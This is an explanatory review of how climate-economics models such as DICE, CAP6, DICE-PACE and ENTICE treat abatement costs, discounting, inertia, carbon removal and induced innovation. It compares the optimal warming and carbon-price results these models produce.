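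Optimal warming in 2100 then fell to 2.7 °C in the working paper and 2.6 °C in the article published in 2024, even though the 2023 backstop starts at a higher price than the 2016 one. Barrage and Nordhaus had almost doubled the damage coefficient and lowered the average discount rate from 4.2% to 3.9%. They had also changed the cost side of the model by making nearly all greenhouse gases abatable, which gives the planner more emissions to cut. The working paper leaves a full breakdown of these changes to future research.

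The two 2023 editions use the same backstop price, exponent and rates of decline, yet the optimal control rate in 2100 is 76% in the working paper and 84% in the article. For the article, Barrage and Nordhaus adjusted the discount rate for uncertain economic growth and the riskiness of climate investments, with the rate declining over time. These changes probably explain most of the extra abatement in 2100, when the control rates differ most.

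Emissions don't reach zero this century under the optimal policy in either edition. In the working paper, the world still emits 24.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2100, a little over half of the 2020 figure. Atmospheric carbon dioxide then falls slightly by 2150.

In the model, the choice between these policies makes little difference to the present value of the world's consumption. In the published article, the optimal policy adds $120 trillion, an increase of about 1.8%, and the 2 °C policy adds $107 trillion. The gap is 0.2% of the total, and Barrage and Nordhaus write that "the wealth hill is flat at the policy maximum". Modest changes in assumptions can therefore move the optimum a long way, and a planner who misses it by half a degree loses little.

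### Changing one assumption at a time

The working paper includes runs that change only the discount rate or only the damages. The higher-damage run uses a damage coefficient about three times the standard one, based on a review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. All the runs in the next table use the same abatement cost curve.

| Run | Carbon price in 2040 | Control rate in 2050 | Control rate in 2100 | Warming in 2100 |
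|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimal policy | $90 | 40% | 76% | 2.73 °C |
| 5% discount rate | $58 | 30% | 56% | 3.03 °C |
| 4% discount rate | $82 | 36% | 66% | 2.88 °C |
| 3% discount rate | $128 | 47% | 79% | 2.62 °C |
| 2% discount rate | $176 | 64% | 95% | 2.22 °C |
| 1% discount rate | $176 | 72% | 100% | 1.85 °C |
| Tripled damages | $176 | 67% | 100% | 1.93 °C |

Barrage and Nordhaus present no run with a different cost curve. As a rough substitute, the formula implies that halving the backstop price would raise the 2050 control rate from 40% to about 62% if the carbon price stayed the same. A 2% discount rate has about the same effect, and so does tripling the damages, which gives 67%. If the cost curve could be wrong by a factor of two, it is therefore as important as the discount rate and the damages for how much the world should abate in 2050.

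Before testing costs directly, Glanemann and colleagues replaced the damage function in the 2013 version of DICE with one that reproduces the relation between temperature and economic growth that Marshall Burke and colleagues had estimated from national data for 1960–2010. This change alone lowered the optimal warming in 2100 to about 2 °C. Across 1,000 resamples of the historical data, drawn to represent the uncertainty in Burke's estimates, the median optimum was 2.1 °C, with a likely range of 1.8 to 3 °C.

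Fitting DICE's cost function to the detailed energy model REMIND-MAgPIE under three scenarios (one sustainable, one middling and one dominated by fossil fuels), with the rest of DICE unchanged, gave median optimal temperatures of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 °C. Changing the cost curve therefore moved the optimum by only about 0.2 °C.

Glanemann and colleagues attribute this result to the cost of holding warming to a given level, which rises towards infinity as that level approaches today's temperature. When damages are large, the optimum lies close to this limit, and neither somewhat higher damages nor somewhat cheaper abatement can move it much. This is a good argument, but all three cost curves came from one energy model, and the position of the limit depends on the assumption that nobody removes carbon from the air on a large scale this century. The damages are also contested. When Glanemann and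 colleagues used earlier estimates by Melissa Dell and colleagues, the optimum ranged from 1.7 to 4 °C, depending on the specification.

A 2020 study by Hänsel and colleagues, cited in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024), lowered DICE's optimal warming still further. It updated the model's damages and discounting, which made DICE consistent with a 1.5 °C target.

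### A cost curve without a ramp

Bauer and colleagues built a model of their own, called CAP6, and its optimal carbon price starts high and falls. They constructed its abatement costs from the bottom up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sorts ways of cutting emissions into cost brackets, the highest of which is $100 to $200 a ton. Bauer and colleagues priced every option at the top of its bracket and treated options that save money as free. They then added up the potential of all the options and fitted a curve:

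τ(x) = τ0 × (e^(ξx) − 1)

Here τ is the marginal cost, x is the fraction of emissions removed, and τ0 and ξ are constants. The cost starts at zero and rises ever more steeply, much as in DICE, but the curve keeps rising beyond the range of the data instead of ending at a backstop price. Costs fall by 1.5% a year regardless of policy. The model can also make abatement cheaper as people do more of it, but the main runs leave this out because Bauer and colleagues had no reliable way to calibrate it.

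The planner in CAP6 differs more from the one in DICE. It faces uncertain damages, which it learns about over time and which exceed 50% of output in the worst case. It is strongly averse to risk, so it cuts emissions early to rule out such outcomes. At a discount rate of 2%, it soon abates about 85% of emissions, and expected warming in 2100 is 1.47 °C. At 1.5%, it stops all emissions immediately.

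Bauer and colleagues attribute the falling price entirely to cheaper technology. In their model, the planner makes deep cuts from the start, so the price falls as those cuts get cheaper. In DICE, the planner moves up the cost curve faster than the curve falls, so the price rises. Both models have a convex cost curve that falls every year regardless of policy, so these features alone cannot explain the rising price in DICE.

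The level of the costs still matters. DICE's curve already reaches $230 a ton at a control rate of 50% in 2020, while the most expensive option in the data behind CAP6 costs $200. To test the effect of higher costs, Bauer and colleagues moved every option up one bracket, so that the free options cost $20 a ton and the most expensive ones $400. They consider this "no free lunches" version closer to curves like DICE's. At a 2% discount rate, it raised the 2020 price by 20%, reduced abatement from about 85% to 70%, and increased warming in 2100 from 1.47 to about 1.7 °C. Raising the discount rate to 2.5% with the original costs increased warming to 1.96 °C, about twice as large an increase as the higher costs caused.

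Across many runs of the model with randomly drawn assumptions, discounting accounted for most of the variation in the carbon price before 2100, and the speed of technical progress accounted for most of it later. These runs varied how fast abatement becomes cheaper but kept the starting cost curve fixed, so they can't measure the effect of errors in today's cost estimates.

At the same 2% discount rate, optimal warming is 2.2 °C in DICE and about 1.7 °C in CAP6, even with CAP6's more expensive cost curve. Differences in risk and damages probably explain some of the remaining half-degree gap. Limits on how fast emissions can fall probably explain some too, because CAP6 lets the planner eliminate most emissions almost immediately at no extra cost.

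### Removing carbon from the air

The 2023 version of DICE does not allow net removal of carbon dioxide from the air until after 2120, so carbon removal doesn't affect the control rates above for this century. It has an effect only later, in the stricter runs. In the working paper's 1% discount run, warming falls from 1.85 °C in 2100 to 1.56 °C in 2150, partly because of removal and partly because oceans and land continue to absorb carbon. Under the standard optimal policy, warming stays almost flat, at 2.73 °C in 2100 and 2.78 °C in 2150.

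Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues (2023) object in *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* that DICE implies identical marginal costs for abatement and removal. In DICE the world must also abate all emissions before it can remove any carbon, because a single control rate covers both. In reality, some companies could remove carbon while others were still emitting it.

Bauer and colleagues cite estimates of $50 to $1,000 for removing a ton of CO2 from the air. If removal cost $300 a ton in 2050, it would replace DICE's $515 backstop, and nobody would pay more than $300 to abate a ton. On DICE's curve, abatement would stop at a control rate of about 71%, and reaching zero net emissions would mean removing the other 29% from the air.

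When Rebonato and colleagues modelled carbon removal with its own costs, based on the latest IPCC report, the optimal policy limited warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C and cut emissions more gradually than a policy without removal would need to. At its peak, removal would reach around 40 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as the world now emits. They also changed the climate equations, made growth uncertain and roughly tripled the damage coefficient from the 2016 version of DICE. Tripling damages is enough to bring warming below 2 °C in the 2023 version, so the low temperature is weak evidence about the effect of removal. The more gradual abatement is better evidence, because it follows from having a cheaper substitute for cutting the last tons of emissions.

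Other modellers have treated carbon removal more cautiously. Glanemann and colleagues ruled it out for this century in their main runs. When they allowed it, the optimal temperature in 2100 was lower still. Bauer and colleagues added a premium to the cost of removal that makes it too expensive to use before 2100. Their planner therefore can't undo early warming by spending more later, which strengthens the case for acting early. They acknowledge that a breakthrough in capturing carbon from the air would weaken this result.

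The limits on the control rate matter most for the 1.5 °C target, which Barrage and Nordhaus call infeasible in the published article. Emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years, either through a drop in output of around 75% or through an implausibly fast increase in abatement. When they lifted the limits for the working paper, the model met the target with a carbon price of $400 in 2040, at a present-value cost of almost $1 quadrillion. On DICE's cost curve, a $400 price corresponds to a control rate of about 80% in 2040, but the limits allow only 48%.

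## DICE with slow-changing energy systems

In the 2023 version of DICE, only the limit on how fast the control rate can rise stops the planner from replacing most of the world's power stations, cars and furnaces within a few years. The 2016 version had no such limit. When Grubb and Wieners (2020) multiplied its climate damages by ten in *Modeling Myths*, the planner cut emissions to a quarter of their former level in the first five-year step and to zero soon after. This was expensive because the cut was deep, but the abatement cost curve added nothing for its speed.

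In *Modeling myths* (2021), Michael Grubb, Claudia Wieners and Pu Yang call the underlying assumption "temporal independence", meaning that the cost of cutting emissions in one period does not depend on earlier cuts or affect the cost of later ones.

Grubb and colleagues argue that three features of real energy systems contradict the assumption of temporal independence. Inertia is the extra cost of changing quickly. Induced innovation means that building clean technology makes it cheaper. Path dependence means that past choices, such as which roads and pipelines a country built and which regulations it adopted, change which future is cheapest. Grubb and colleagues call temporal independence a "myth" and think economists should give this assumption as much attention as they have given climate damages.

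### Charging for the speed of change

Their remedy adds a second term to DICE's abatement cost function. In the notation of the earlier sections, it reads:

Λ = θ1 × [(1 − p) × μ^2.6 + p × K × s^2.6]

Here s is the speed of change, the amount by which the control rate μ rises each year. The first term is DICE's own formula multiplied by 1 − p, and it is a lasting cost, which people pay every year that emissions stay below the no-policy level. The second term is a transitional cost, which people pay only while the control rate is rising. The parameter p, the "pliability" of the energy system, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the share of each. At p = 0 the formula is the original DICE curve. Grubb used a speed term as early as 1995, in a model called DIAM.

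Changing energy systems quickly costs money partly because owners must scrap working equipment before it has paid for itself. It also leaves people in old industries without jobs while new industries lack skilled workers, as Yang and Wieners explain in *Today's green investment is tomorrow's emission reduction* (Advanced Science News, 2021).

K converts speed into cost. It equals T^2.6 / 3.6, where T is a characteristic transition time in years. The reason for this odd expression becomes clear if the control rate rises steadily from 0 to 100% over N years, ignoring discounting and any fall in θ1:

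1. With p = 0, the yearly cost climbs from nothing to θ1. Added up over the whole rise, it comes to θ1 × N / 3.6.
2. With p = 1, the speed is 1/N throughout, so the yearly cost is constant. The total is θ1 × N / 3.6 × (T / N)^2.6.
3. The two totals are equal when N = T.

If the transition time is set to 30 years, a 30-year transition costs the same under the original curve as with full pliability. With full pliability, a 15-year transition costs six times as much as under the original curve, and a 60-year transition costs about a sixth as much. Once emissions reach zero, the cost is still θ1 every year under the original curve, but there is no further cost with full pliability.

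In a two-period example, a country must reach zero emissions in the second period, at a cost of $100 billion. For simplicity, one kind of cost rises with the square of the control rate, and the other with the square of the rate's increase since the previous period. The country can halve its emissions in the first period or wait.

| Pliability | Halving emissions in period 1 | Reaching zero in period 2 after an early start | Reaching zero in period 2 after waiting | Each later period at zero emissions |
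|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.5 | $25 billion | $62.5 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 | $25 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion | $0 |

Starting early costs $25 billion in every row. At pliability 0, it saves nothing in the second period, so its only benefit is the pollution avoided in the first. At pliability 1, it saves $75 billion in the second period, so the country would start early even if first-period emissions did no harm.

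Grubb and Wieners also describe what happens if a government pushes an energy system off its usual course and then stops paying. At pliability 0 the system returns to its old path because fossil fuels are still cheaper, while at pliability 1 it stays on the new path because nobody gains by going back. Past spending therefore keeps its value at pliability 1, much as it does in Gan's model of safety knowledge, although this comparison is an inference from the two formulas.

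### How long energy transitions take

Grubb and colleagues estimate that a major energy transition takes 20 to 40 years, based partly on how long equipment lasts. Coal plants typically run for about 40 years, and homes last about 50 on average. They cite a 2014 estimate that the power plants then in existence would emit about 300 billion more tons of carbon dioxide, with a range of 98 to 578 billion tons for plant lifetimes of 20 to 60 years.

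The paper also looks at how fast new technologies spread. Nuclear power took about 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual share in leading countries, and coal took about 30. Wind turbines took 15 years to mature in Denmark, their first market, and spread much more slowly worldwide. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, rich countries needed 25 to 33 years to adjust, and their fuel mix changed little outside electricity.

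Some transitions were faster. Nuclear power grew from 1% to 25% of France's energy mix in ten years, and coal's share of British electricity fell from 35% in 2013 to under 5% five years later. Each of these changes took place in one country's power sector, so they are weak evidence of how fast the whole world could replace its vehicles, buildings and steelworks. Solar capacity grew from 15 to 500 gigawatts within a decade, but by the end of that decade solar still supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity.

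The lifetimes of power stations and the growth of technologies' market shares are physical evidence that energy systems change slowly, but they don't determine T, which measures how steeply costs rise with speed. Grubb, Lange and colleagues (2023) chose a value more directly in *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy*, setting their transition time at 15 years, close to the median of 13.5 years in a review of detailed energy models. Their cost formula is scaled differently, so this corresponds to about 37 years in the earlier formula with squared costs, which is within the range of 20 to 40 years. The figure comes from other models and not from observed transitions.

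As evidence for path dependence, Grubb and colleagues compare rich countries. Energy use per person differs by a factor of almost three between countries with similar incomes, and geography and trade explain only a modest part of this. Emissions per person in Europe and Japan have been less than half the North American level for decades, with no sign that the gap is closing. They cite a study of 33 countries that also found no convergence in energy productivity. If one path were cheapest for every country, some convergence would be likely. But persistent differences in fuel taxes could also explain part of the gap, in which case countries might converge if their taxes did.

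### How pliability changes the optimal policy

Grubb and colleagues added their cost function to the 2016 version of DICE to make DICE-PACE. With zero pliability, the planner initially spends only 0.055% of world output on abatement, rising towards 1% over a century. With full pliability and a transition time of 30 years, spending starts at about 0.3%, more than five times as high, and warming stays below 2.3 °C. These runs use DICE's modest damages. If damages are tripled, spending in the fully pliable case starts at 1% of output and warming stays below 2 °C.

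The working paper tests transition times of 20 and 40 years. At full pliability, emissions fall almost in a straight line to zero within about 40 to 70 years, whereas on the original curve they don't reach zero until the next century. Warming stays below 2 °C with the 20-year transition time and below 2.5 °C with the 40-year one, about a degree less than in the standard case.

With a transition time of 20 years, the discounted cost of abatement over two centuries also falls as pliability rises, from $22.6 trillion at pliability 0 to $19.0 trillion at 0.5 and $2.4 trillion at 1. The last figure is so low because the planner in the fully pliable case takes about 40 years over the transition, twice its characteristic time. By the formula above, this costs about a sixth as much as the same path on the original curve, and abatement costs nothing once the transition is complete.

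A later post by Grubb gives much higher spending for the standard case. Spending peaks when emissions reach zero early in the next century, at close to 5% of output, or about ten times its initial level. At pliability 0.5, it peaks in about half the time and at half the level. At full pliability, it starts above 1% of output, stays there for a couple of decades and then declines. These figures come from a simpler model whose cost curve is lower at first than DICE's, so its planner abates and spends more from the start.

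The 5% does not come from DICE itself. When Grubb and colleagues ran the 2016 version on its standard assumptions, spending peaked at 0.8% of output. In the 2023 version, the optimal control rate of 84% in 2100 costs about 1.7% of output. In each account, spending rises for a century without pliability and is highest in the early decades with it.

When Grubb used the same initial cost curve in his simpler model and DICE-PACE, the recommended initial spending was almost the same at every pliability. He concludes that DICE's equations for economic growth make very little difference to this result compared with the assumptions about abatement costs.

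The 2023 paper solves the simpler model by algebra, and its results can be used to separate the effects of inertia and pliability. With zero pliability, emissions drop by about a third at once and then rise for the rest of the century, and warming passes 2.5 °C by 2100. Spending grows from under $500 billion a year to over $1.5 trillion a year. With full pliability, the planner spends over $1 trillion a year from the start, emissions reach zero around 2065, and warming peaks at about 1.6 °C. The published version, *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* (Grubb, Lange and colleagues, 2024), describes the conventional gradual policy as a special case that arises only when these dynamic features are insignificant.

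In the 2023 paper, greater inertia (a longer transition time) on its own slightly reduces the initial effort when the planner weighs costs against damages, because slower action costs less. The extra ambition comes from pliability, which removes the lasting cost of clean energy. Comparing pliability 0 with pliability 1 therefore partly compares expensive with cheap abatement. Inertia matters more when the planner must meet a fixed temperature limit. In the fully pliable case, the initial effort is then proportional to the square of the transition time.

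The results also remain sensitive to discounting. With rising emissions, no pliability and no backstop, the optimal initial effort in this model is proportional to 1/r^6, where r is the discount rate. Halving the rate would make this effort 64 times larger.

Much therefore depends on how pliable the real energy system is. Grubb and colleagues suggest a pliability between 0.5 and 1, as a contention for further research rather than an estimate. Grubb and Wieners point to electricity, where renewables have become as cheap as fossil fuels in many places after large initial spending, and infer that pliability there was close to 1 all along. That inference depends on how much of the fall in cost the spending caused, because costs that fell with time alone would also have made renewables cheap.

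Full pliability is less plausible for the last tons of emissions. A cement works needs energy every year to capture its carbon dioxide, and an airline that uses synthetic fuel must keep buying it. Those costs may fall, but they continue after the transition. Grubb and Wieners acknowledge that pliability and the transition time may vary hugely between sectors, which a single global value cannot represent.

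### Starting with the most expensive option

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) shows that, even with no innovation, it can be wrong to follow the usual advice from a cost curve, which is to begin with the cheapest measures and work upwards as the carbon price rises. In the paper's model, a planner can cut emissions only by investing in equipment, such as insulation or clean power plants, which then lowers emissions for decades. Building more in one year costs more per unit, because skilled workers and factories are scarce.

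Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 years to insulate all its houses. Each year's work costs the square of the percentage of houses insulated that year. Insulating 5% a year for 20 years costs 20 × 25 = 500 units. If the country spends the first 15 years on cheaper measures elsewhere, it must insulate 20% a year in the last five, which costs 5 × 400 = 2,000 units. It can therefore be worthwhile to start on the houses early, even though other measures are cheaper per ton at first.

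The general rule compares building one more unit this year with building it next year. Waiting saves a year of interest and wear on the equipment. It also means a year of extra emissions, and if construction is becoming more expensive, a higher price for the unit. At the best pace, these balance:

yearly capital cost per ton avoided = carbon price + yearly rise in the cost of building

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues call the left side the levelised cost of conserved carbon. For example, an electric car that costs $7,000 more than a petrol car and avoids 1.43 tons a year costs about $4,900 for each ton avoided per year. With 5% interest and 10% wear a year, its levelised cost is about $730 per ton. Early in a transition, when the cost of building is rising, the planner should accept a levelised cost above the carbon price. Later, as the work nears completion and building slows, the levelised cost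 should be below the carbon price.

A comparison of a cost-curve model and an investment model of seven sectors between 2007 and 2030 shows how much inertia matters. Both models had to meet the same cap on total emissions at the same total discounted cost. Their carbon prices were almost equal, at $17 and $18.60 a ton. In the first year, the planner with the cost curve spent $100 billion and cut emissions by 12 billion tons, about 40% of the world total. The planner who had to build equipment spent $300 billion and cut less than 1 billion tons. Because the total costs were set equal, this difference reflects only timing, which makes the comparison a cleaner test of inertia than the one in DICE-PACE.

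In the same exercise, a $25 measure in industry could be preferable to a $15 measure in buildings. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues attribute this to industry's higher costs and larger potential for cuts. But in their input figures, buildings have the larger potential, 6.0 billion tons a year against 4.1 for industry, so the higher cost of industrial equipment must explain the result.

The argument has two limits. It assumes that workers and factories are scarce, which may not hold in a recession. It also doesn't call for different carbon prices in different sectors, because a single price would lead firms to invest in the right order if they fully trusted the government's future carbon price. The rule matters most where governments use other policies or where firms don't believe the announced price. The argument is separate from the one about innovation and holds "even when no technical change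 is expected", according to a VoxEU summary of the work.

### The case for waiting

Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds set out the best-known case for delaying emissions cuts in *Nature* in 1996. They compared emission paths leading to the same final concentration of carbon dioxide, and argued that staying close to business as usual at first and cutting more sharply later would be cheaper for three reasons. Money invested elsewhere in the meantime grows, so less has to be set aside today to pay for later cuts. Power stations and factories last for decades, so replacing them when they wear out is cheaper than scrapping them early. Clean technology will also improve. They did not recommend doing nothing in the meantime, because the later cuts would depend on research and on changes in new equipment.

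Grubb and colleagues use the long life of equipment to argue for the opposite policy. Replacing a coal plant at the end of its life is cheaper than closing it early, but building a new one commits its owner to decades of emissions or to a loss if the plant shuts early. By their account, the world's stock of carbon-emitting equipment has grown by almost 50% since the late 1990s. DICE's standard optimal path would add much more.

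In a second reply, published in 1997, Minh Ha-Duong, Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade combined inertia with uncertainty about how strict the final limit must be. In the two-period example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the country will have to reach zero emissions in the second period. At full pliability, waiting has an expected cost of $50 billion. Halving emissions in the first period costs $25 billion, plus an expected $12.5 billion in the second, for a total of $37.5 billion. At pliability 0, waiting still has an expected cost of $50 billion, but starting early has an expected cost of $75 billion, because the early cuts do not reduce the cost of reaching zero later.

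Vogt-Schilb and colleagues' results partly reconcile the two positions. In their investment model, emissions fall slowly at first, as Wigley and his co-authors recommended, but spending starts high. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for emission cuts than for the investment that makes later cuts possible.

Grubb and Wieners themselves set out several possible defences of the static curve. One is that inertia makes little difference because DICE's optimal path is smooth anyway. They reply that the path is smooth only because the planner knows the future, whereas real governments will have to change course when they learn something new. The standard path also becomes abrupt late on. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Modeling Myths of Climate Change*, emissions take 80 years to halve and then only 10 to halve again.

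The 2023 version of DICE, released after this critique, partly addresses it by limiting how fast the control rate can rise. Raising the rate from 5% to 100% takes at least about 40 years, the upper end of the range Grubb and colleagues give, so the planner has to start early to reach a high rate on time.

Grubb and Wieners object to limits of this kind because people can pay to retire old equipment early and build new equipment faster. Under their formula, with full pliability, a transition time of 30 years and the 2023 version's cost of zero emissions in 2020, raising the control rate at DICE's maximum pace would cost about 1.3% of world output a year. Doubling the pace would cost about 8%. Reaching zero within five years, as the 1.5 °C target would require, would cost nearly three times the world's output every year, so the formula, like the limit, effectively rules out a transition that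 fast.

Another defence is that other policies should handle innovation, so a model of emission cuts can take future technology costs as given. Grubb and Wieners reply that modellers who accept this can no longer claim that their models find the cheapest way to cut emissions. Economists used such models to argue that a uniform carbon price was better than subsidies for solar power, which *The Economist* in 2014 called by far the most expensive way of reducing carbon emissions. If those subsidies helped to make solar power cheap, their cost per ton at the time did not reflect most of their benefit.

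## Climate models in which research lowers the cost of abatement

Whether the solar subsidies were worth the money depends on how much they lowered the cost of later solar panels. DICE cannot be used to estimate this, because its backstop price depends only on the date. Since the 1990s, economists have built models in which policy itself makes abatement cheaper, an effect they call induced technological change. They broadly agree that it lowers the cost of climate policy, but disagree about how much and about whether it is a reason to cut emissions sooner.

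### Two sources of knowledge

In *Induced technological change and climate policy*, the Stanford economist Lawrence Goulder (2004) describes two ways that climate policy can bring about technological change. In the first, a carbon tax makes fossil fuels more expensive, so firms spend more on research into using less of them. In the second, called learning by doing, firms that adopt clean methods get better at them with practice. A typical estimate for new technologies is that costs fall by 20% each time cumulative experience doubles.

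Both channels can enter an abatement cost function through a stock of knowledge, H, which divides the cost. DICE has no such term, but adding one to its formula would give

Λ = θ1 × μ^2.6 / H

If H rises from 1 to 2, every ton costs half as much to abate. The channels differ in what adds to H. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, studied both in one small model. Schwoon and Tol, in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, reuse its equations and numbers:

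Research: yearly increase in H = 0.005 × H + 0.0022 × √(R × H)

Learning by doing: yearly increase in H = 0.005 × H + 0.0022 × √(A × H)

R is the amount of research and A the amount of abatement. The first term is the 0.5% yearly progress that happens without policy. In the second term, existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to produce, but because of the square root, doubling the knowledge that research adds each year takes four times as much research. Because researchers are scarce, the price of research rises with the amount, so four times as much research costs sixteen times as much. Learning by doing costs nothing beyond the abatement itself.

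### Research, learning and the timing of cuts

An invented example shows how the two channels affect timing. A town must remove 100 tons of carbon dioxide over two decades. Removing A tons in a decade costs A² dollars, and the town does not discount future costs. Without innovation, it minimizes its total cost by removing 50 tons in each decade.

| Source of progress | Tons removed in decade 1 | Tons removed in decade 2 | Carbon price | Total cost |
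|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | $100 | $5,000 |
| $500 of research halves the costs of decade 2 | 33 | 67 | $67 | $3,833 |
| Each ton removed in decade 1 cuts the costs of decade 2 by 1% | 45 | 55 | $60 | $3,689 |

Research makes tons cheaper to remove later, so the town shifts work to the second decade until the last ton removed in each decade costs $67.

With learning by doing, the town also has a reason to act early, because every early ton lowers later costs. The last ton of the first decade costs $90 to remove but saves $30 in the second, so the town removes it at a carbon price of $60. Even so, the town removes slightly less in the first decade than it would without learning. It removes more in the first decade if it has to remove 250 tons over five decades and practice in the first lowers costs in all four later ones. It then removes 62 tons in the first decade and 47 in each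 of the others, compared with 50 in every decade without learning.

Goulder and Mathai found the same pattern in their general model. In the research version, the planner abates until the marginal cost equals the carbon price. New research can't change the stock of knowledge on the first day, so it affects abatement then only through the carbon price. The prospect of cheaper abatement later lowers that price and so reduces early abatement. In the learning version, the planner abates until the marginal cost equals the carbon price plus the value of what people learn from the last ton abated. The carbon price falls but the value of learning is positive, so early abatement can rise or fall.

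Learning by doing increased early abatement in nearly all of Goulder and Mathai's simulations. Schwoon and Tol call this effect strong, but Goulder and Mathai describe the effect of innovation on timing as very slight.

In their model, induced innovation always lowers the optimal carbon tax when the planner has to meet a limit on the concentration of carbon dioxide, whichever channel the innovation comes through. When the planner instead weighs costs against benefits, innovation lowers the tax as long as damages are convex in the concentration, meaning that each extra ton does more harm when the air already holds more carbon. Cheaper abatement then leaves less carbon in the air, so the next ton does less harm. If each ton did the same harm regardless of the concentration, the optimal tax would not change.

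DICE would meet this condition over most of the relevant range. Its damages rise with the square of warming, and long-run warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so damages are convex in the concentration up to about 2.7 times the pre-industrial level, or roughly 760 parts per million.

The savings depend heavily on the type of policy. Goulder reports that in the model he built with Mathai, induced innovation cuts the cost of staying below 350 parts per million by 51%, below 550 by about 30%, and below 838 by only 7%. When the planner weighs costs against benefits, research lowers abatement costs by 2.3% and raises the net benefits of climate policy by 0.7%. Innovation saves more under a strict limit because the limit requires expensive abatement, where better technology cuts costs the most.

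The effect of innovation on total abatement is less clear. The abstract of the 1998 working paper calls it generally small, but the abstract published in 2000 says it can be large, especially with learning by doing.

Neither version of the model includes a cost for changing abatement quickly. Schwoon and Tol added one that rises with the square of the yearly change in abatement, similar to but simpler than the transitional cost in DICE-PACE. In their central case, this cost makes up about a third of all discounted costs over the next century. It raises early abatement so much that learning by doing adds little to early abatement and may even reduce it. Schwoon and Tol conclude that inertia matters much more than innovation for the timing of cuts, although innovation still makes a concentration limit considerably cheaper to meet.

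Other models give learning by doing a larger role. Alan Manne and Richard Richels found that it lowered the cost of a 550 parts per million limit by 42% to 72%. Goulder points out that most of this saving comes from lower emissions in the scenario without climate policy, because clean electricity gets cheaper there too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning that policy causes.

### What energy research displaces

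Scientists and engineers take years to train, so energy research draws some of them away from other research. Economists call this crowding out. The loss can be large, because society usually gains much more from research than the firms that pay for it do.

In R&DICE, his 2002 version of DICE with induced innovation, Nordhaus assumed that total research spending was fixed, so every extra dollar for energy research came out of other research. He also ruled out any switch from carbon fuels to capital or labour, which left research as the only way to cut emissions. Goulder describes the net benefits of induced innovation in a 1997 version of the model as fairly small. Nordhaus concluded that induced innovation matters less than using existing technology to substitute capital or labour for carbon fuels.

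Paolo Buonanno, Carlo Carraro and Marzio Galeotti assumed nearly the opposite. In their model, a single stock of research raises productivity across the economy and also lowers emissions, so research prompted by climate policy makes people richer.

David Popp (2003), in *ENTICE*, tested both assumptions against American data for 1972 to 1998. An extra dollar of energy research was associated with a $0.41 fall in other research, and he concluded that crowding out is partial. But the standard error was 1.09, so the data are compatible with both complete crowding out and none. Popp assumed 50% crowding out in his main runs.

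ENTICE (Popp, 2004) adds a stock of energy-saving knowledge to DICE. With more of this knowledge, the economy can produce the same output using less fossil fuel. Popp assumes that research returns four times as much to society as ordinary investment, so the model removes four dollars of ordinary investment for each dollar of other research that energy research displaces. At 50% crowding out, a dollar of energy research displaces 50 cents of other research and therefore costs society two dollars of ordinary investment on top of the dollar itself.

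In Popp's ENTICE model, an optimal carbon tax adds $1.74 trillion to the present value of consumption if energy research stays at the level it would have without climate policy. If research responds to the tax, the gain is $1.88 trillion, 8.3% more. The research response hardly changes the optimal tax and lowers the temperature after a century by only 0.04%. When Popp held emissions fixed, the extra gain was still 8.1%, so almost all of it comes from cheaper abatement.

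Research increases only slightly in Popp's model because the carbon tax is small. His optimal tax for 2005 is about $10 per ton of carbon, or less than $3 per ton of carbon dioxide, and it raises the price of fossil fuel by 3.5%. He had estimated from patents that energy research rises by 0.35% for each 1% rise in energy prices, so the tax increases energy research by only a little over 1%. The 2023 version of DICE puts the social cost of carbon at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020. A tax at that level, adjusted for inflation, would raise Popp's fuel price by about a third and, at the same rate of response, cause roughly ten times as much extra research. The effect is therefore modest partly because the version of DICE that Popp started from had low damage estimates.

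The result also depends on crowding out. The next table gives Popp's figures for the extra gain from induced research under the optimal tax.

| Assumption | Extra gain from induced research |
|---|---|
| Main case, with 50% crowding out | 8.3% |
| Complete crowding out | 1.8% |
| No crowding out | 43.6% |
| No crowding out, with research held at the main case's level | 9.5% |
| Subsidies that correct underinvestment in energy research | 14.0% |
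| Each research dollar saves $2 of energy instead of $4 | 4.3% |

Most of the jump to 43.6% comes from the extra research people do when it displaces nothing. If research stays at its usual level, removing crowding out raises the gain only to 9.5%.

Popp argues that models with learning by doing overstate the benefits of new technology because learning displaces no other research in these models. This is a fair criticism of how they count costs, but it doesn't show that people learn less from practice than the models assume. Popp says that learning by doing is important and objects only to treating it as the sole source of progress.

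### A backstop that research improves

Research in ENTICE can only save energy, so the model has no solar or wind power for research to improve. Popp (2004), in *ENTICE-BR*, later published as an article in 2006, adds a carbon-free backstop with its own stock of research knowledge, H_B:

backstop price = initial price / H_B^0.4

Each doubling of this knowledge lowers the backstop's price by 24%. Fossil fuels and the backstop are imperfect substitutes, so some people use the backstop even while it is more expensive, as they do with wind power in very windy places. Popp tried initial prices of $400, $1,200 and $2,000 for the amount of backstop energy that replaces a ton of carbon.

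At the middle price, the optimal policy is worth $1.88 trillion without a backstop, $2.15 trillion with a backstop whose price never changes, and $2.31 trillion with a backstop that research improves. The backstop alone therefore adds 14.2% to the value of the policy, and research on it adds another 8.6%. Some of this research happens in the model even without a carbon tax. When Popp counted only the research that the tax causes, the gain was 6.8%.

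Without any climate policy, the price of the backstop falls by 14% to 30% by 2105, depending on Popp's assumptions, and the optimal carbon tax changes that price by less than 1%. The planner cuts emissions slightly less when backstop research responds to policy, because fossil fuels will become obsolete sooner and it makes sense to use more of them now. This agrees with Goulder and Mathai's result for research.

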